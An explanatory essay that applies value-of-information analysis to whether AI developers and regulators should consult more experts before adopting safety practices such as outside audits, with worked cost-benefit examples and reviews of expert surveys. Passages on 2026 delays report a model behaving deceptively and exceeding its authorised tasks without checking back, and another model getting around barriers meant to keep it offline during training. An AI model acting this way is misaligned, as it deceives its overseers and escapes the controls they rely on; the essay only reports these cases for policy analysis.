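# When to ask more experts before adopting an AI safety practice: value of information, prior beliefs and costs

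## The decision and the ideas needed to analyse it

Value-of-information analysis, a part of decision theory, estimates before anyone runs a study how much its findings would improve a decision. The study's funder can then compare that improvement with the price. AI developers and governments now repeatedly face a question of this kind when they choose whether to consult more experts before adopting an AI safety measure or to decide on what they already know.

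In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 specialists about 50 proposed safety and governance practices. On average, the respondents agreed with every one. A second survey might well return the same result, which seems unlikely to change what a developer or regulator does. A survey that can't change a decision wastes money and time. Whether a new survey could change one depends on what the decision-maker believes now, what is at stake, and what the new experts might plausibly say.

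### Safety practices and the people who choose them

A safety practice is a policy, process or technical measure that an AI developer adopts to reduce risk, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. In a third-party model audit, people from outside the company examine its model. In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer works out before release what harm the model could do, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In incident reporting, the developer tells a public authority, or sometimes other companies, when something has gone wrong.

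Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators turn the standards into law. They note that in reality the steps often run in parallel. So a developer decides for itself, a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization decides what competent work looks like, and a legislature or regulator decides for everybody.

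Incident reporting is well on its way to becoming a legal requirement. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies that train the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 72 or 24 hours, depending on the case, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act, California's 2025 transparency law (SB 53) and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit all call for risk assessment, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that these texts leave the methods largely undefined.

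Audits are the most open of the three. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The state was also considering whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and Governor Gavin Newsom first convened a group of experts to make a recommendation by November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

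There is little direct evidence on whether such practices work. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which a hasty response could entrench ineffective policies and a slow one could leave society exposed to serious risks. Asking experts is quicker than waiting for a track record, but it still takes time and money.

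### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A purchase can illustrate this, and all the numbers in it are invented. A buyer is considering a used car. If the gearbox is sound, the car is worth $1,500 more to the buyer than the asking price. If the gearbox is failing, a $3,500 repair will leave the buyer $2,000 worse off. The buyer puts the chance of a failing gearbox at 20%. The expected value of buying is then

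0.8 × $1,500 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $800.

Walking away is worth zero, so the buyer should buy. The $800 is the buyer's average gain per car over many purchases like this one, though no single purchase yields that amount.

A risk-neutral decider does not mind how widely outcomes spread around the average. For such a decider, the best choice today is the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain that payoff may be (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*). The uncertainty matters when deciding whether to find out more before choosing.

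### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The buyer's 20% is a prior: the probability that a decider gives to a claim before new information arrives. The posterior is the probability of the same claim once the decider has taken the information into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(claim) is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior.

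Suppose a mechanic offers to inspect the car. This mechanic gives a warning for 90% of failing gearboxes and, mistakenly, for 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 cars like this one, 20 have failing gearboxes, and the mechanic gives a warning for 18 of them. The other 80 have sound gearboxes, and the mechanic gives a warning for 8 of those. That makes 26 warnings, of which 18 are right, so after a warning the probability of a failing gearbox is 18/26, or about 69%. The mechanic passes the other 74 cars, 2 of which have failing gearboxes, so after a clean report the probability drops to about 3%.

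Working in odds is quicker and makes the contribution of the evidence easier to see. The prior odds of a failing gearbox are 1 to 4. A warning is nine times as probable when the gearbox is failing (90%) as when it is sound (10%), and this factor of nine is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by nine gives 9 to 4, which is 69% again. If a mechanic warned every customer about every car, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the warning would not change the buyer's belief.

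### Expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining experts' judgements, often as probabilities, when data are scarce. An organiser words the questions precisely, collects the answers in a set way and combines them by a stated rule. In the Delphi method, a common variant, experts answer, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over one or more further rounds.

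AI safety researchers already use expert judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts the Delphi method to put probabilities on the claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One such claim is that the AI system will go offline within a day of the main safety claim becoming false. Laboratory measurement cannot settle this, because it depends on whether executives would follow the emergency protocol when doing so costs them a lot of money, so someone has to make a forecast. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also treats expert judgement as a distinct kind of evidence, for use where measurements or models are incomplete.

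Expert judgement can be unreliable, however. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numerical estimates from specialists as an obstacle to modelling AI risk. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% probable happen about 70% of the time.) Another problem lies as much in the question as in the experts. If experts would endorse a useless practice almost as readily as a useful one, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should shift belief very little. We would see near-universal agreement in that case, but we would also see it if nearly all the proposed practices were good, and a count of endorsements cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

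### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In the car example, the buyer would buy without an inspection and expect to gain $800. With an inspection, the buyer buys unless the mechanic gives a warning. Over 100 cars, heeding the warnings avoids 18 losses of $2,000 and gives up 8 gains of $1,500, for a net benefit of $24,000, or $240 per car. An inspection is therefore worth paying for at $100 but not at $300.

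That $240 is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the expected gain from an imperfect source before subtracting its cost. The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the source was typically a batch of measurements. A panel of experts can also be the source, if someone can estimate how their answers relate to the truth.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth with certainty. An infallible mechanic would catch all 20 failing gearboxes and never warn the buyer against a sound car, which is worth $400 per car. No inspection of the gearbox, however thorough, can be worth more than that to this buyer. This upper limit is useful because calculating it requires no assumptions about how good the study would be. Fenwick and colleagues recommend stopping the analysis if the research would cost more than the EVPI. If it would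 cost less, a particular study may still not be worth its cost, because real studies give imperfect information. The next step is then to estimate that study's expected value of sample information (EVSI).

Both quantities are zero when nothing the decider could learn would change the choice. Suppose the gearbox repair cost $1,000 instead of $3,500. The buyer would then come out $500 ahead even with a failing gearbox, and so would buy the car whatever the mechanic found. The buyer is still just as unsure about the gearbox, but an inspection is worth nothing for the decision to buy. Fenwick and colleagues make the same point about medical research, where resolving even great uncertainty about a quantity has no value if that quantity does not affect the decision.

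Information can also be worthless because its source is too weak, even when knowing the truth would be valuable. In the example of the $3,500 repair, suppose the only mechanic in town warns about 90% of failing gearboxes and 60% of sound ones. A warning then raises the probability of a failing gearbox from 20% to only 27%. Buying remains the better option until that probability reaches about 43%, so the buyer buys whether or not the mechanic gives a warning. The EVSI is therefore zero, although the EVPI is still $400.

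Suppose a regulator already intends to require outside audits. Another survey of AI experts would help with that decision only if the experts might realistically give an answer that would lead the regulator to drop or change the requirement. New endorsements would raise the regulator's confidence without changing the rule. The same survey might be worth a good deal to a regulator who leans narrowly against the requirement, because endorsements could change that regulator's decision.

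The value of a survey has to be assessed separately for each decision-maker and each decision. A survey that does not change one developer's plans may still change another's, or help a legislature that needs stronger grounds before it compels anyone to adopt a practice. A survey may also make a decision more legitimate, which can be a good reason to run one, but this is a separate benefit from improving the decision.

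### Where the method comes from

The standard treatment is Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), written to apply subjective probability to business problems. Raiffa and Schlaifer separated two tasks that statisticians had tended to combine: choosing an action once the results are in, and choosing whether to run the study at all. They called the second task preposterior analysis because it is done before the posterior is known. The analyst works out the posterior that each possible result would produce and the best action under that posterior, then averages the values of those actions, weighting each result by how probable it seems in advance. The terms expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and expected value of sample information (EVSI) appear in the book.

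Raiffa and Schlaifer held that where only one study is possible, or where each new round carries a substantial fixed cost, the decision whether to collect data "must always depend critically on the prior distribution". The prior hardly matters once a large body of results is in hand, because people who started from very different opinions then often reach nearly the same conclusions. Recruiting a panel of experts carries a substantial fixed cost, so the decision to recruit one depends on the prior. A decider who thinks the evidence is too thin to state a prior therefore cannot avoid the problem by asking for more evidence, because deciding to ask already requires a view about what the experts are likely to say.

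Ronald Howard of Stanford University named the subject in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory". Claude Shannon's theory of communication had measured information by probabilities alone, so two equally improbable events carried the same amount of information regardless of their consequences. Howard argued that a measure of what information is worth to a decision-maker must also include those consequences.

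Health economists have since become the most active users of the method. They typically ask whether a health system should pay for a new treatment now or wait for another trial. In a worked example by Fenwick and colleagues, a choice among three treatments affects 100 patients a year for five years. Perfect information about that choice would be worth about $47 million, so a trial that costs more is not worth running.

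Analyses of this kind now appear regularly in health journals, but Fenwick and colleagues write that their uptake in real decisions "remains limited", partly because people find them complex and hard to interpret. *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, an editorial on the same guidance, adds that research funders do not routinely use quantitative methods to set their priorities. AI safety is in a weaker position because someone deciding about model audits has to rely much more on judgement when setting a prior, while a health economist can usually draw on clinical data.

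## Writing down the options, benefits and costs

Two experts who both endorse "outside audits" may have different practices in mind. One may picture a consultant who spends a week checking a developer's paperwork, and the other a team that spends two months attacking an unreleased model. Averaging their probabilities that an audit works would then mean little. Such mismatches are likely because experts use terms loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that people use terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for different actions, by different actors, that reduce risk in different ways.

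The decider first has to describe the practice precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a developer had adopted it. The description also needs to include who is deciding, the alternatives, a time span and a unit of measurement. These choices affect the answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts an organisation emphasises, whom it involves, how it measures success and how much risk it will accept.

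### An audit before release

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI developer has finished a new model and can hire an outside team to audit it before release. The auditors would spend ten days looking for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that goes beyond users' instructions, and the developer would fix any serious fault they found. The decision covers only this release, and the developer counts costs and benefits over the following year in millions of dollars. For simplicity, it gives harm to the public the same weight as harm to itself.

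The audit works if auditors of this kind can find serious faults that the developer's own tests miss. It is worth B = 100 if it works and nothing otherwise. The developer pays the cost c either way, and p is the developer's probability that the audit works.

| | Audit works (probability p) | Audit does not work (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 − c | −c | 100p − c |
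| Do not adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is all zeros because the developer measures the audit's effect relative to an unaudited release, not because an unaudited release is harmless.

Adopting yields p(B − c) + (1 − p)(−c) on average, which simplifies to pB − c. This is positive when p is greater than c/B, so c/B is the adoption threshold. If B = 100 and c = 40, the threshold is 40%. A developer with p = 50% gains an average of 10 units by adopting, and one with p = 30% loses an average of 10.

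If c = 5, the threshold is only 5%, so a developer who thinks the audit has a 10% chance of being useful should still buy it. If c = 120, the developer should not buy it even if it is certain to be useful. Whether to adopt a practice is therefore a separate question from whether it probably works, and an expert who thinks it probably won't work can still favor adopting it.

### Adopting part of a practice

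The developer might also buy a shorter audit. If half an audit cost half as much and brought half the benefit, it would never be the best choice, because its expected value would be half of pB − c. Whenever that value is positive, the full audit is worth twice as much. Partial adoption can be the best choice when the first part of the benefit costs less than the rest.

Suppose a short audit costs 10 and is worth 40 if it works, while the full audit still costs 40 and is worth 100. The short audit beats no audit when p is above 25%, and the full audit beats the short one only when p is above 50%. A developer with p = 45% should therefore choose the short audit, which has an expected net benefit of 8, compared with 5 for the full audit. If the developer had compared only the full audit with no audit, it would have wrongly chosen the full audit, because p is above the 40% threshold for that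 comparison.

Anthropic's waiting period is a recent example of adopting a practice in part. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would stop companies from using a much stronger new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls this version inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed wait, but its share of the benefit could be much smaller. If researchers need a month to discover that a model is dangerous, a two-week wait gives little protection.

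### What a practice costs

Surveys of experts often leave out the cost, c. Schuett and colleagues, for example, recorded agreement among their respondents, but their results don't show how high c would have to be before those respondents stopped agreeing.

Staff and computing are the most visible costs. The auditors charge a fee and run tests on expensive hardware, while the developer's engineers set up access and answer questions. Larger safety programmes can need many more people. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. A developer estimating the cost of such a move should include the value of the work these people would otherwise have done, which may be far more than their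 salaries.

Some of that lost output may be safety work, because the engineers who can explain a model to auditors are often the ones who would otherwise be repairing it. OpenAI described a similar demand on staff in August 2026, after halting some of its research for security reasons. Its staff reviewed the halted workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume, and some workloads needed further changes first. If an audit takes a month of these engineers' time, its downsides include the risk they would have removed in that month.

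The cost of leaked secrets is harder to estimate because a leak may never happen, so c includes only the expected cost. Developers can lower this cost by showing auditors less, but then the auditors find less, so p also falls. This seems to be happening with the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let in. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

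A safety practice can also make the product less useful. While developing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The company then had to choose between more persistence and more assurance that the model would not do anything unsafe or unauthorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). A model that stops to ask permission is safer but finishes less work on its own.

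The invented cost of 40 units might break down like this:

| Kind of cost | Invented calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | fee, engineers' time, hardware | 8 |
| Delayed release | 10 days at 1.5 units a day | 15 |
| Lost usefulness | extra caution in the released model | 5 |
| Leaked secrets | 1% chance of losing 400 units | 4 |
| Displaced safety work | repairs that staff postpone | 8 |

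A developer who counted only the first row would put the threshold at 8% instead of 40%.

### The evidence on delay from 2026

Delay is the largest item in the table, and there were several public examples of it in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, then its latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

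In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

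The same month, a different OpenAI model got around the barriers meant to keep it offline during training. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that the pause had a competitive cost. In November OpenAI added that requiring researchers to produce stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training slows its releases but lets it proceed with more confidence.

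Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

The 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's proposed law would impose a different kind of cost. It would slow the development of later models, by an amount that depends on how much the new model would have contributed to that work. The company could still sell the new model during the wait and use it for safety research, as Diario TI explains, so it need not lose any sales. Entering the wait in the table as 90 days of lost revenue would therefore greatly overstate c.

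The cost of an ordinary release delay depends on whether the developer loses earnings or only receives them later. Suppose the new model earns 1.5 units a day more than the old one. A ten-day delay costs 15 units if the model's successor still arrives on schedule, because the new model has ten fewer days on sale. If the successor is also delayed by ten days, the developer still earns most of that money, but later, unless customers have left for a rival in the meantime.

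The developer also has to work out which delays the practice causes. The auditors need ten days even if they find nothing, so those days belong in c, as does the expected delay from false alarms. A delay to repair a genuine fault occurs only when the audit finds one, so it should be subtracted from B instead. (The example ignores repair time to keep the arithmetic simple.) In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, it would be wrong to count the whole lost release as a cost of the tests, because they showed that the model was unfit for release, and OpenAI might have had to withdraw it later at greater expense.

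A safety practice may also offset part of its cost by attracting staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but also that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. A developer that gains good staff this way should subtract their value from c. However, Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic this way, and he doesn't estimate what it gave up or what the recruits were worth.

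### Whose costs to count

The 40 units include only the developer's costs, but a regulator deciding whether to require the audit has to count everyone's. Suppose that licensing and supervising the auditors costs the government 5 units per release, and that users lose 15 by waiting ten days for a better model. These bring the total to 60. Suppose also that 10 of the developer's 15 units of delay cost are profits that go to a rival. The regulator should leave those 10 units out, because the rival gains what the developer loses. The total is then 50, so the regulator's threshold is 50%, compared with the developer's 40%.

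A rule that covers all developers would also reduce the developer's cost, since its rivals would have to wait too. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep developers that put safety first from falling behind, according to People Matters. A cost estimate from a company that acted alone may therefore be too high for a regulator considering a general rule. The benefits to a company can also differ from the benefits to society, which is one reason decision-makers with the same evidence may disagree.

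### Where the benefit comes from

B is the harm that a working practice prevents, on average. It has three parts:

B = baseline risk × share of that risk removed × size of the harm

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model causes a disaster costing 10,000 units ($10 billion) in its first year, and that a working audit halves that chance. Then B = 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100, as in the example. If the baseline risk were 1%, the same audit would be worth 50, and at a cost of 40 its threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. Two experts who agree about how good auditors are can therefore still disagree about hiring them, because one thinks the model is more dangerous.

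The baseline is the risk that remains after existing safeguards. thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models before release, and considers outside testing equally basic by now. For such a developer, one more audit can remove only risk that the existing tests have missed, so an estimate based on a company that tests nothing would greatly overstate the benefit.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

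The size of the harm is the most contentious of the three parts, especially when the harm is human extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending on that risk would be justified, using the same ingredients. In Jones's model, society spends an amount x on reducing the risk, and the remaining risk is

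δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values an American life at $10 million, in line with US safety regulators, and gives future generations no weight. After allowing for the ten-year wait, a life is worth about 120 years of average consumption. Removing all the removable risk is therefore worth 1% × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 years of consumption per person. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which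 lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with the extinction risk ranging from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and similar ranges for the other main inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

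The 8.1% is an average across simulations, each of which finds the best spending as if society knew the true inputs. The best budget for a government that must set one without knowing the inputs may not be 8.1%.

Justifying a large safety budget does not show that any particular practice deserves a share of it. Suppose an audit removed one-thousandth of a 1% extinction risk. With about 340 million Americans at $10 million each, B would be $34 billion, and the threshold for a $40 million audit would be about 0.1%. Almost any practice would pass a threshold that low, including many that do nothing. It is then more useful to compare practices that compete for the same staff and money, and the displaced safety work included in c matters more than the fee.

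A commenter raises a related objection under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), Impatient_Longtermist's forum post about Jones's paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). The commenter points out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than Jones's value of a life, so the same money might save far more people elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones is following the conventions of government cost-benefit analysis, which would count only American lives. That reply is fair for a US regulator that can't spend the money on health abroad, but a philanthropist can, and should count the benefits forgone there as a cost.

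Others object that $10 million per life comes from decisions about small risks to individuals and leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. In Jones's main case, giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, nevertheless defend the conventional method for governments. They argue that giving full weight to the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government cannot ask for, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

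A decider who distrusts all these prices can use Anthony Barrett's method for catastrophic risks, which avoids pricing lives altogether, or work backwards from the cost. With c = 40 and p = 50%, the audit is worth buying if B is more than 80, or $80 million. At $10 million per life, that means preventing eight deaths on average. Someone who could never put a price on extinction may still easily decide whether a working audit would do at least that much good.

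### When a practice partly works

So far we have assumed that the audit either works or fails, but a real one might catch some serious faults and miss others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it achieves nothing, a 40% chance that it brings 50 units of benefit and a 30% chance that it brings the full 100. The average benefit is 50, the same as for an all-or-nothing audit with p = 50%, so the developer should buy either audit at a cost of 40. However, a study could be worth more in one case than in the other.

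The audit could also do harm. thezvi worries that a company could game its risk reports, and a clean report on a dangerous model might lead the developer to drop other precautions. If the 30% chance of no effect were instead a 20% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of false reassurance that did 50 units of harm, the average benefit would fall from 50 to 45 and the expected gain from 10 to 5.

Asking experts only whether audits work doesn't show how large a benefit they have in mind. Two experts may both say yes, one thinking of an audit worth 50 units if it works and the other of an audit worth 100. If each audit costs 40 units, the first needs an 80% chance of working to be worth buying, and the second needs only 40%.

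## Forming a prior belief about whether a practice works

In the earlier example, an AI developer should buy an outside audit if the probability that it works is above 40%. The developer still has to estimate that probability, p.

A long record of past audits would be the best basis for the estimate. Without one, an analyst can combine weaker sources. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this to judge how far worrying test results from AI models should raise estimates of bioterrorism risk. It draws on historical cases, expert elicitation and reference class forecasting, in which a forecaster starts from how often something happened in similar situations. For an AI audit, these might be safety inspections of aircraft or audits of company accounts. Those could give very different starting points, so the analyst should state which comparison they chose and why.

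### The track record so far

The evidence closest to a track record is about frontier AI safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out which dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and what precautions they will take if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but calls their effectiveness uncertain. Most are recent, little information about them is public, and there are no standardised external audits, so outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply. The frameworks also tend to lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, which makes it harder to judge afterwards whether a framework worked.

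An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about safety measures in general. It adds that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications, so a measure that worked on a chatbot may not work on a newer agent.

If hardly anyone has checked whether a practice works, a developer has learned very little and should keep p, its probability that the practice works, close to what the reference class suggests. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to set p at 50% or to be pessimistic. But if auditors had examined 50 models and missed serious faults in most of them, the developer should lower its p for auditing.

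Individual cases inform the prior a little. Rai reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. So testing can find a serious fault in a new model, and the finding can stop a launch. This supports outside audits to the extent that it confirms there are serious faults to find. But the developer's own staff found these faults, and an outside audit is worth its fee only if it finds what they miss. One case also can't show how often testing catches serious faults, because undetected faults go unreported.

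### What specialists endorsed in 2023

Because there is so little direct evidence, much of the argument for particular practices relies on surveys of experts. Schuett and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. They invited 92 specialists, chosen for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and 51 replied. Each statement in the survey described something that should be done by "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build AI able to match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know".

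Respondents could skip 20 of the 50 statements. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. That is enough time to give an opinion but not to weigh an audit's benefits against its costs.

For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed that labs should adopt it. Only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices reached 98% agreement:

- pre-deployment risk assessment
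- evaluations for dangerous capabilities
- third-party model audits
- red teaming
- safety restrictions on released models
- monitoring of released models and their uses
- internal review of research before publication

The least popular idea was that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models (mean score 0.4). It was the only one without majority support: about 42% agreed, 29% were neutral and 16% didn't know. The next lowest scores were for avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release (0.7). Avoiding capability jumps drew the most disagreement, but only 16.2% opposed it.

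Enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, had the highest rate of "I don't know" responses, at 25.5%. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know the term, and say they should have explained it better. A low score in this survey can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with a practice as well as doubts about it.

Lab employees favoured the practices most, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. If those people also know more about what works, their support should raise p.

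But lab employees gave lower ratings than others to some of the practices that could most constrain their employers. Their average rating for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 among other respondents. For notifying a government before deployment, their average was 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 25 lab employees and 13 academics in the sample, both could be due to chance.

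### The Unjournal's criticisms and the authors' defence

The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of this survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both reviewers rated the survey highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in one of the reviews. Both reviewers also had serious reservations.

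The first reviewer worried that the sample over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms, and noted that more than 40% worked at AGI labs. Schuett and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. Their list probably leaned towards experts they knew, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. But they point out that the field was small and that their 92 invitations covered many of its leading experts.

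That is a good defence of the survey as a record of what the field believed, but a weaker defence of it as evidence that the practices work, because an entire field can share a mistake. Schuett and colleagues themselves suggest that later surveys should include people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

The second reviewer objected to the choice of statements. Some came from practices that labs already followed or planned to follow, so lab employees were partly rating their own employers' policies. Others came from published proposals and conversations with experts, which favour ideas that somebody already likes. This matters a great deal for p because a survey can show whether experts can tell good practices from bad ones only if it includes some bad ones, and it is not clear that this one did.

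The first reviewer also argued that the statements captured agreement in principle, and asked whether respondents would still support outside audits that significantly delayed product releases. Delay could change many answers, since it was the largest item in the invented cost table for the ten-day audit.

Schuett and colleagues expected this objection. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies practices that others can then work out in detail. This seems right for a standards body choosing which practices to develop first, but a developer deciding whether to spend 40 units on a particular audit needs those details now. Respondents may also have had different dates in mind, since the statements didn't specify whether labs should act immediately or only as they approach AGI.

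### A question about effectiveness

In August 2024 a second group of researchers asked something closer to p. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk:

- disruption of critical sectors such as infrastructure
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
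- bias and discrimination

Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the survey. For some of the measures, the table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
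| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Risk limits that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

Agreement on audits was lower than the 98% of the year before. The wording may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to agree that companies should do something than that it will reduce a named risk, but the two surveys also had different respondents. The wide ranges suggest that a single p for "audits" is too crude. Some respondents, for example, doubted that audits would catch biases or slowly developing risks. A developer that mainly fears its model will help someone build a weapon should estimate p for that danger.

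Uuk and colleagues told respondents to take for granted that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a capable regulator would supervise them. The answers are therefore about the probability that a measure works if people carry it out well. To get p, a decider has to add the chance that they do:

p = P(works if well run) × P(well run) + P(works if badly run) × P(badly run)

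Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is 75% confident that a well-run audit would work, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the auditors will get enough access and time. If a badly run audit is useless, p is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. In their comments, several respondents raised the concern that audits may be badly run, citing the lack of standard methods and the need for independent, competent auditors.

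The survey also left out costs. Uuk and colleagues warn that respondents who thought a measure would reduce a risk did not necessarily want it adopted. People from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of those who finished, so the survey may have missed the people best placed to say how these measures work in practice.

Both surveys predate today's models. At the time of the second, the most prominent models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Auditors have had time to improve since then, but the models they examine have also become far more capable, and it isn't obvious which change affects p more.

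### Forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

A much larger and newer survey asked for probabilities instead of agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

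The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for three of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
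|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10% and all were above 5%.

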